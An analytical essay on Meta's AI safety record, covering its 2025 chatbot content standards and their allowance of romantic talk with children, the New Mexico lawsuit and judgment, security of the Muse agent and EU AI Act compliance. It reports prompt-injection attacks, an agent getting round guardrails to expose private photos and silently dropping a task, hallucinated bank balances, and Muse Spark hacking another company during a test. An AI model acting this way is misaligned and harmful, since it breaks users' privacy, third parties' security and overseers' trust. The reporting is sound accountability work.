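In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," that defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots (republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). One rule let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Another let it describe a child as attractive. The document also gave a reply admiring the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as an example of an acceptable response.

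The rules barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta does not allow children under 13 to have accounts, so the second rule, as Reuters quoted it, did not cover the teenagers who were allowed to use the apps.

The standards were loose on other subjects too. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for a characteristic such as race, so Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The chatbot could also invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it said the story was untrue. The standards barred definitive medical, legal or financial advice using phrases such as "I recommend," but Reuters found that they still let chatbots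 produce false medical information.

Meta's staff could set strict rules when they wanted to. For example, the standards prohibited generating a topless picture of Taylor Swift if a user asked for one, and suggested showing her with an enormous fish instead.

According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them erroneous and said that Meta's policies already prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, though he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

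The rules specified where a chatbot had to stop and gave sample sentences on either side of that line. Although a document this long can contain a mistaken example, that level of detail looks more like a decision than a mistake. The document did warn that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." That is a fair caveat for any minimum standard, but Meta set the minimum for children too low.

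### How a written rule becomes behavior

Employees and contractors apply rules like these by reading the chatbot's answers and marking each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Developers then train the model to give acceptable answers more often. They can also use the same definitions to train filters and to count failures before a launch.

If a 14-year-old asked a chatbot to act as a boyfriend and it played along tenderly, a contractor could mark the answer as acceptable under the 2025 standards. Training would then do nothing to discourage such answers, a test would count them as passes, and a filter built from the same labels would let them through. Meta's researchers had relied on the same effect when they trained Llama Guard. Permitting the chatbot to flirt with children is enough to make it happen, even without an instruction to do so, because the chatbot has learned romantic dialogue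 from its training text and some users will ask for it.

Willison (2025) found it understandable but frustrating that Meta kept its rules confidential, since such documents are among the best available guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Without access to the revised standards, outsiders can't check what Meta now allows on race or invented scandals.

Meta had long written rules for which user posts to remove, but its chatbot rules shaped what its own product wrote. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it.

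The episode also counts against LeCun's optimism about designing guardrails for AI. Meta wrote detailed rules and several departments approved them, but the rules were wrong on one of the easiest questions they covered.

### The warnings inside Meta

Some of Meta's safety staff objected when the company released its companion chatbots in early 2024. Their messages became public on January 26, 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, quoted them in a lawsuit against Meta. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the filing. The claim about Zuckerberg in its headline was the state's allegation, not a court's finding.

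In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that teenagers might use Meta's AI companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked whether the company wanted its products to be known for that.

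Torrez alleged that Zuckerberg had driven Meta to reject its safety staff's advice. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship." In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

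Stone accused Torrez of cherry-picking. He said the documents themselves showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. One message supports Stone, though it describes Zuckerberg as wanting to block explicit conversations for "at least" younger teens. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so the evidence of his views is secondhand. Still, the messages are consistent with the standards that Reuters later found, which banned explicit talk with children but allowed romantic talk.

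Reuters had also reported that Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Common Dreams quotes this account, which came from two people. Meta did not comment on it.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action warned parents. In May, 28 state attorneys general wrote to Meta about reports that Meta AI exposed children to sexually explicit content, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025). Yet Meta removed the rule on romantic conversations only in August, after Reuters asked about it.

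People at Meta, some of them in senior posts, cared about present harms, but in 2024 they lost the argument to people who wanted a freer and livelier product. None of the recorded reasons for that choice depends on a view about AI catastrophe, so skepticism about AI risk explains little of it. The choice also doesn't fit the skeptics' usual defense, which is that attention saved on distant dangers goes to current ones.

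### Changes for teenagers

Meta first retrained its chatbots to avoid discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers, as The Decoder (2025) reported in August. On October 17, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang described a fuller set of safeguards in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025).

They wrote that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta designed the characters not to encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to direct teenagers to expert help where appropriate. It intended their answers to be no more mature than a film for ages 13 and up. Because some teenagers claim to be adults, Meta also used AI to guess which users were underage and applied the same protections to them.

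Meta had overstated the comparison with films. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which rates American films, Meta added a note to the article that the association had not rated or endorsed anything on Instagram and that the experience "may not be exactly the same."

Mosseri and Wang also announced new parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to block particular characters, turn off private chats with all of them, and see the topics their children discussed with AI. The announcement came 19 months after the employee's message about the rejected controls, and the new controls were narrower than what staff had asked for. The content standards had covered both the characters and the Meta AI assistant, but *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that parents could turn off only the characters.

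On January 23, 2026, ten days before the New Mexico trial began, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The pause also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software classifies as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant. Engadget linked the decision to the reports of sexual conversations, while Meta presented it as a step toward a better product. As of July 2026, Meta's article gave no date for the new characters.

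The pause is the strongest of these measures because it prevents harmful conversations by blocking teenagers' access to the characters, but it depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. The assistant's protections depend on that too, and on the chatbot following its rules.

### What the tests can show

The best-known outside test, which the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, came before all of these changes. The newspaper posed as a 14-year-old girl and talked to a chatbot that used the voice of wrestler and actor John Cena. The chatbot promised to "cherish your innocence" and then described a sexual scenario, according to Wccftech. Meta accused the newspaper of manipulating its products but said it would add measures to prevent such use.

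Meta's complaint has some merit, because a reporter who keeps pushing a chatbot toward sex can't show how often such conversations happen. But teenagers push chatbots too, and even one such conversation was enough to show that the safeguards of the time could fail with a user who had given a child's age.

This test does not show how well the safeguards work now. Most public evidence on that comes from Meta's descriptions of what it designed the chatbots to do. Meta's report on Muse Spark gave no failure rates for everyday harms.

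Even a low failure rate could matter. An expert testified at the trial that Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. If one in ten of them talked to the assistant once a week, and the safeguards failed in one conversation out of 1,000, there would be about 1,000 failures a year in one small state. Outside researchers could measure the real rate with test accounts of different ages, long conversations and attempts to get around the rules. They would also need accounts that give a false adult age, since Meta's age detection has to catch such accounts before any other protection applies.

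### Inquiries and investigations

The Reuters report led to inquiries within days. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, sent a letter telling the company to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, also wrote to Meta, asking why a company that claims to keep children off its platforms had written repeated examples of chatbots talking to them. Both senators' offices published their letters.

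On August 18, 2025, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making custom chatbots. Capriel (2025) reported in *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services* that the investigation concerned claims that the companies misled people into treating chatbots as mental health tools. A week later, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and 11 other recipients to stop harming children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025).

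In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. Such an order gathers information for a study and does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

### The New Mexico judgment

Only the New Mexico case had produced a court ruling on Meta's chatbots by August 2026. The state sued in December 2023, before Meta's companion chatbots existed, over sexual exploitation and other harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. On March 24, 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jurors reached the number of violations by counting young people whom Meta had not properly informed of the risks on its platforms, and their count doesn't list chatbots separately.

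On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that Meta had helped to create a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. In his ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that this harm extended to sexualized conversations with Meta's chatbots. For that finding, he relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots. The finding does not settle Torrez's allegation about Zuckerberg.

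The judge was impatient with the argument that users had misused the chatbots, because he thought such misuse was to be expected. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how determined teenagers are to get around its age checks, yet it expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. His reasoning is also a reply to Meta's complaint about the Wall Street Journal, since a safeguard for teenagers has to work when they test it.

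He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The first ban is much stricter than the 2025 standards because it covers romance and protects everyone under 18. The second is close to what Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024.

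Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms because he thought such an order would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He raised neither obstacle in his passage on chatbots. Douek's distinction may explain the difference, since a chatbot's words come from Meta's product, not from another user.

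The order has several gaps. It applies only in New Mexico, and PBS noted that it sets no deadline and that Meta planned to appeal. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years." The judge also exempted WhatsApp from his orders, although people can use Meta AI there. He refused to appoint a child safety monitor, so the state has to find violations itself and go back to court.

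Twenty days after the ruling, Meta announced a settlement of about $18 billion with 52 other attorneys general over the design of Facebook and Instagram. Meta's summary of the terms (Meta, 2026) listed daily time limits, a night block and an independent auditor, but nothing on chatbots. Torrez, whose state did not join, told Fortune that he had hoped for a nationwide version of New Mexico's "direct ban" on romantic and sexualized chats. He was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who signed the settlement, called chatbots "a comparable concern" the same day.

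## Security of Meta's AI agents

A chatbot harms people mainly through what it writes to them, but an AI agent can also send emails, spend money and delete files, and its user may learn of a mistake only afterward. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, a month after confirming that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The agent shares its name with Meta's Muse models and runs on one of them, Muse Spark.

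### Why an agent needs different safeguards

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email contains instructions for Email-Bot to collect its user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. A model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow.

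The attack requires an agent that can read untrusted material, access private data or sensitive systems, and send data out or make changes. Willison (2025) had warned against nearly the same combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and Meta built on that warning. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have any two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must replace that approval. Email-Bot could, for example, read mail only from close friends or wait for its user to approve each draft.

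A personal agent is useful largely because it has all three properties. Muse reads its user's mail and the web, remembers details of the user's life, and acts on what it knows. It also keeps working after the user closes the app. In 2025, Meta conceded that background work would fit the rule badly because stopping for approval disrupts it. The company planned to study whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, and Muse now relies partly on such a system.

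Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps, but it isn't enough for a product with millions of users. If an attacker emailed a million users and succeeded 0.7% of the time, as in the AgentDojo test of Muse Spark 1.1, about 7,000 agents would follow the attacker's instructions unless something else stopped them.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at MSL, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta modeled Muse, its personal agent, on OpenClaw. If a specialist can lose files this way, ordinary users need protection that doesn't depend on their expertise.

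### How Meta built Muse

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at MSL, wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that the design should make them rarer and less harmful.

Each user gets a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer in Meta's cloud. It holds the user's files and the data from any service the user connects. This separation should stop one person's agent from reaching other people's data or Meta's own systems. Inside the machine, Muse and the programs it runs stay in an isolated cell, while the safety software and stored passwords stay outside it. An attacker who gained full administrator rights in the cell would not automatically control the rest of the machine.

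These walls do little about harm inside them. A hijacked agent that can already read its user's mail can find secrets there without breaking out. The walls are also software, so they can have flaws, and they don't keep Meta out. Meta (2026) promised that Muse would not share conversations with its advertising systems and let users opt out of having their conversations train its models. But only a later version, promised for the end of 2026, would encrypt the whole machine with a key that Meta doesn't hold.

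Muse can log in to a service without seeing the password, and it can pay with a one-time card number. This stops an attacker from tricking the agent into revealing the real password or card number. The agent can still misuse an account after logging in, for instance by buying the wrong thing.

A separate agent called Sentinel controls what leaves the machine. When Muse tries to do something on the internet or in a connected service, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Muse can't override the decision. Users can let Muse read their mail but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Sentinel should therefore stop a hijacked Muse from forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger.

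Sentinel will have more trouble with harm that travels through a permitted channel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which the isolation worked as designed but files still leaked through a destination the system trusted. Similarly, if someone lets Muse email colleagues freely, an attacker could use it to send those colleagues false information. Meta also runs classifiers outside the cell that look for injected instructions in what the model reads and writes, much as LlamaFirewall does, but like any filter they will miss some attacks.

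Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The request goes to the user without passing through the model, so a hijacked agent can't reword it. Users can also read a log of what Muse has done and plans to do.

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions protects them only if they read what they approve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so users probably reject more than 7% of harmful ones. Meta's executives told Axios that they knew about the problem. Muse therefore asks for confirmation of more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

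This makes the user's attention and Sentinel's sorting more important. Suppose Sentinel wrongly allows 2% of harmful actions, blocks 48% and refers the other half to the user, who approves one in five of those. Then 12% of the harmful actions go through (0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2), most of them with the user's consent. If the user approved only one in 50, the total would fall to 3%. Meta can reduce these mistaken approvals by showing users exactly what they are approving, but it has published no figures on errors by either Sentinel or its users.

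### Complaints in launch week

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the company delayed the release of its Muse agent in April to make it more secure. He said the extra work had let Meta "hit the minimum bar" for giving Muse to the public, though nobody could promise that it would never make a mistake.

Some Meta employees were still reporting problems that week. When someone asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed personal photos stored in iCloud. An employee told Muse to watch for tickets, but it stopped checking after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. Another employee was delighted and called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon. Meta did not respond to Paul's questions about these incidents.

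The photo incident is the most worrying of these because no attacker was involved. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task and treated a safeguard as an obstacle. Paul also reported that a surge in AI-assisted coding and problems with agents had increased major technical and security incidents inside Meta by 40% from the year before, and that staff spent 70% more time dealing with these incidents. Those figures cover the whole company, so they don't measure Muse's safety, but the people securing it were busier than usual.

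### The flaws before and after launch

Shortly before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws in the isolation of the virtual machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive internal Meta databases. Several were in the Linux software Meta uses to run the machines, so Meta had not created all of them. The problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

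According to an internal post by three Meta executives, this work began on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends." Some of it therefore probably continued after the public started using Muse. The teams reduced the number of internal systems the agents could reach and restricted where the machines could connect.

An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to keep the launch on schedule, and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private." Meta had postponed the launch in April when it thought the agent wasn't ready, but by the source's account it was unwilling to do so again in September. Koebler noted that a late security push is not unusual before a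 major launch.

Outside researchers found more flaws once Muse was public. One could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta initially rated the flaw at the third-highest of five severity levels and decided to add a clearer safety warning. It did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. The researcher had reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays up to $300,000 for valid reports and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The program worked in this case, but a warning is a weaker remedy than a fix because it leaves users to avoid a danger they may not understand.

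None of these accounts describes an attacker using the flaws against a real user. But they show that the virtual machine, which in theory looks like the most secure part of the design, needed urgent fixes in its first weeks.

### Messages that seemed to belong to someone else

In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described more internal complaints that Muse had sent employees messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. One employee, who used Muse to check the weather and tides when fishing, received the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's data.

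If he had been right, the separation between users' data would have failed. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) summarizes a different explanation from a member of Meta's superintelligence staff. Meta had built in prompts that made Muse start conversations between sessions, and the model sometimes made something up when it had nothing real to report. It tended to make things up about "the most uncomfortable topics," such as money and security. Meta confirmed that the messages without context were hallucinations.

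That is much better than a leak, but a feature meant to keep people engaged caused it. None of Muse's barriers could have prevented it, because Sentinel and the virtual machine control where data goes, not whether a message to the user is true. Users can't tell an invented bank balance from a stolen one, so a false alarm like this could make them ignore a real leak later.

Another complaint involved real data. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. Signal encrypts messages on their way between phones, but anything that can read a phone's notifications can read the text once it arrives. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, while Meta's spokesperson said that users must opt in. These accounts may differ because employees test versions the public doesn't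 have. Confirming that ordinary users get a clear choice would require checking the public version's settings. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents.

### The August 2026 breach

The most serious known incident with a Meta model happened outside the Muse product. Irregular, the security company that had run some of Meta's hacking tests in April, misconfigured the test environment while evaluating Muse Spark 1.1 and left the model with internet access. The model then used a security flaw in another company's service to break in. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the model also made changes to that company's internal system. The Information first reported the breach without naming the company affected,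 and Meta confirmed it on August 5.

Irregular said in a statement that the model had neither escaped from a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated, and that no issues remained open. Irregular was preparing a white paper on how to contain models during such tests. Meta, too, stressed the tester's mistake in its statement.

That mistake explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked a system outside the exercise. A model taking a hacking test will look for weak targets, and unless it recognizes which systems are outside the test and leaves them alone, the network settings are their only protection. LeCun blamed OpenAI's incident on a leaky sandbox, and that explanation fits this incident even better. But a safety practice that works only when every contractor configures every test correctly will eventually fail.

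Other developers had this problem before Meta. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), that case differed from Meta's because an agent found an unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. A week before Meta's confirmation, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organizations after the same kind of configuration error as Meta's. In October, according to Willison (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, in one case by guessing passwords.

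Companies founded to make AI safe had the same kind of accident, so the breach is poor evidence that Meta is more careless than its rivals or that its leaders' skepticism caused it. It does reveal a weakness in how the industry tests models. Developers hire outside testers partly to make their results more credible, but when several developers share one tester, a single faulty setup can endanger third parties repeatedly. Before handing over a model with dangerous skills, Meta could require the tester to demonstrate that the test environment is closed, and it could also monitor the connection itself.

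Meta said it was investigating and promised a retrospective. It is unclear whether the company has published one. The statements from August omit how long the model had access, what it changed, and when Meta found out. They also come from the two companies with the most reason to downplay the event.

### Whether the market will make agents safe

On September 15, 2026, a week after the launch, Zuckerberg argued that ordinary business incentives push laboratories to make their agents safe, because people will not adopt misaligned agents (those that pursue aims their users don't share) and laboratories are liable for the harm their agents do. As an example, he cited Muse, which Meta had held back for months without asking its rivals to pause.

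The delay is evidence for this view. Muse is central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI, yet the company gave up about five months of sales to make it more secure. The bug bounty fits this view too, because a public breach would cost Meta far more than $300,000. A leader can accept the argument without believing that AI could escape human control, which may be why Meta put so much work into Muse's safeguards after years of giving less attention to catastrophic risk.

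A company's incentive to buy a safeguard depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and prevents an expected harm of *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm through lost customers and lawsuits. A company that considers only its own costs buys the safeguard when *sH* is greater than *C*. If the safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, a company that would bear 60% of the harm buys it, because it avoids $30 million in losses. A company that would bear only 10% avoids $5 million in losses, so it does not buy the safeguard, even though doing so would save society $40 million on net.

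Harms that users notice have a high *s*. Someone who sees a stranger's bank balance, or thinks they have, may delete the app that day. The August breach was different because the victim was another company, and Muse's future users had no reason to care. Muse launched a month later, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. The breach may have somewhat hurt Meta's reputation with senators and security researchers, but there is no sign that Meta lost customers because of it.

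Some outsiders can protect themselves. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents into customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, according to Ma. A friend whose private messages are in a Muse user's inbox doesn't have that power, and neither does a small firm with an unpatched server. They could sue if an agent harmed them, but they would first have to discover the harm and trace it to the agent.

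Harms that appear late also weaken the argument. Users could not see the flaws that Meta was repairing in August and September, and Muse still reached the top of the free app charts. Liability can come late too, as it did for Facebook and Instagram. Billions of people adopted them, and Meta profited from their design for years before the large penalties and settlements over harm to children came in 2026.

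The argument is weakest for a catastrophe. Courts can't make a company pay more than it is worth, so harm beyond that point adds nothing to its expected costs, and if people lost control of a system, no payment would restore it. Meta's lone delay also worked because the people at risk from Muse were mostly its own users, and waiting protected them whatever other companies did. If a rival's model could escape control, Meta could not protect anyone from it by delaying its own model, even for years. The people who worry most about that danger therefore want the laboratories to slow down together.

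## Voluntary commitments, the EU code of practice and AI laws

A government can hold every laboratory to the same rules, which no company can do by delaying its own product. Between 2023 and 2026, governments moved from asking companies for voluntary commitments to passing laws. Meta signed the early commitments, refused to sign the most detailed set and put tens of millions of dollars into state politics. Yet parts of its April 2026 framework follow the new rules almost word for word.

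### What Meta signed in 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, Meta and six other AI companies accepted eight commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage people to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

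The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Llama 2, which Meta had released three days before signing, was weaker than GPT-4, so Meta could sign without changing that release. Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, was the first Llama model that the commitments could plausibly have covered.

Meta kept most of these commitments in some form. It published long accounts of its red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and it pays people who report flaws. It announced its approach to labeling AI-generated content in February 2024, according to its European policy chief (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Its public reporting became less detailed with Llama 4. Outsiders can't check how well it protects unreleased model weights.

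In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies made more precise promises. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, defining the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each would also not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened, and the framework's "stop" rule matched the Seoul promise. The timing suggests that Meta published it more because of the deadline than because of any new worry about catastrophe. The companies had also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, which Meta did poorly for Llama 4 two months later.

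Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the Seoul summit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded this nonprofit in 2023 to develop common safety practices. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Members share much of this in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta contributes.

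### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act sets out, in broad terms, the legal duties of companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, gives more detail. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) described it as non-binding guidance on how providers can carry out their duties.

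Two of the EU code of practice's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, signatories document each model, keep the record up to date, and give the relevant parts to regulators and to companies that build on the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a single form for this. Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, avoid known piracy sites when collecting training data, and respect websites' machine-readable requests not to use their content.

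The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk." The AI Act presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B, so it was already building models of the kind this chapter covers.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For each model, it identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the remaining risks acceptable, and it must explain that decision to the AI Office in a report. Qualified outside evaluators must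 normally test the model too. The company must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

In July 2025, Meta was already doing some of what the EU code of practice requires, since its first framework had thresholds and threat scenarios. Signing the code would have added loss of control, manipulation and nuclear weapons to Meta's list of risks, and would have let a regulator see the company's reasoning regularly.

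### Kaplan's reasons for refusing

On July 18, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. He said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, but he did not specify those measures in the statement. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan also shared European companies' fear that the rules would throttle AI development and hurt businesses that build on the models.

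Outside testing is the best example in his favor, because the Code is more demanding than the Act on this point. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. Recital 114, a passage that explains the Act, allows the testing to be internal or external. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, cited this passage to argue that outside testing should be optional. The final Code still requires it unless the model is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

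The same paper objected to including manipulation because how much a model manipulates people depends largely on the product around it. That is a fair point about measurement, but Meta builds both the model and the product, so it is better placed than most developers to test them.

"Far beyond" is still an exaggeration. The Act's recitals already mention weapons, cyberattacks and problems of human control as risks, and the Act itself requires companies to assess risks and report incidents. The Code had to add something to the Act to be useful as guidance. Companies may also comply in another way, so a company that has found a better method doesn't have to follow a strict measure in the Code.

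Kaplan was partly right about legal uncertainty too. Signing the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act, and a regulator may disagree with a signatory about which risks are acceptable. But a company that refuses to sign has even less certainty, since it must design its own method of compliance and find out afterward whether the AI Office accepts it.

Copyright may have mattered more than Kaplan's statement suggests. Authors were suing Meta over its use of pirated books to train Llama, and ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* listed a promise not to train on pirated material among the Code's main demands. But copyright can't explain the whole refusal, because according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), Meta refused even after the Commission had allowed companies to sign some chapters and leave out others.

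Kaplan did not argue that catastrophic risks were imaginary. Any large company that wanted fewer obligations could have raised the same objections, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Meta's leaders believed in those risks.

### Who signed and what refusal changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused all three chapters. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either. Meta's main American rivals all accepted the safety chapter, including xAI, which would not accept the rest, so it is hard to believe that the chapter was unworkable.

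Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show that its own measures satisfy the same articles. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that for companies that adopt the Code, the Commission will concentrate on checking whether they keep to it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) predicted that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

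Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, Meta's refusal to sign changed how it has to prove its compliance more than what it has to do.

Meta does have ways to limit its duties under the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Act covers companies wherever they are based. But it applies only to models they offer in the EU, and Meta has kept models out of Europe before, when it withheld license rights to its Llama image models there. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Muse Glimmer's permissive license probably qualifies, but Muse Spark Open's probably doesn't, because companies that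 earn more than a set amount need a separate agreement.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties took effect in stages, and the EU later postponed some of them.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Models already on the EU market before August 2025 must comply |
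| December 2, 2027 | Postponed rules begin for high-risk AI systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Postponed rules begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

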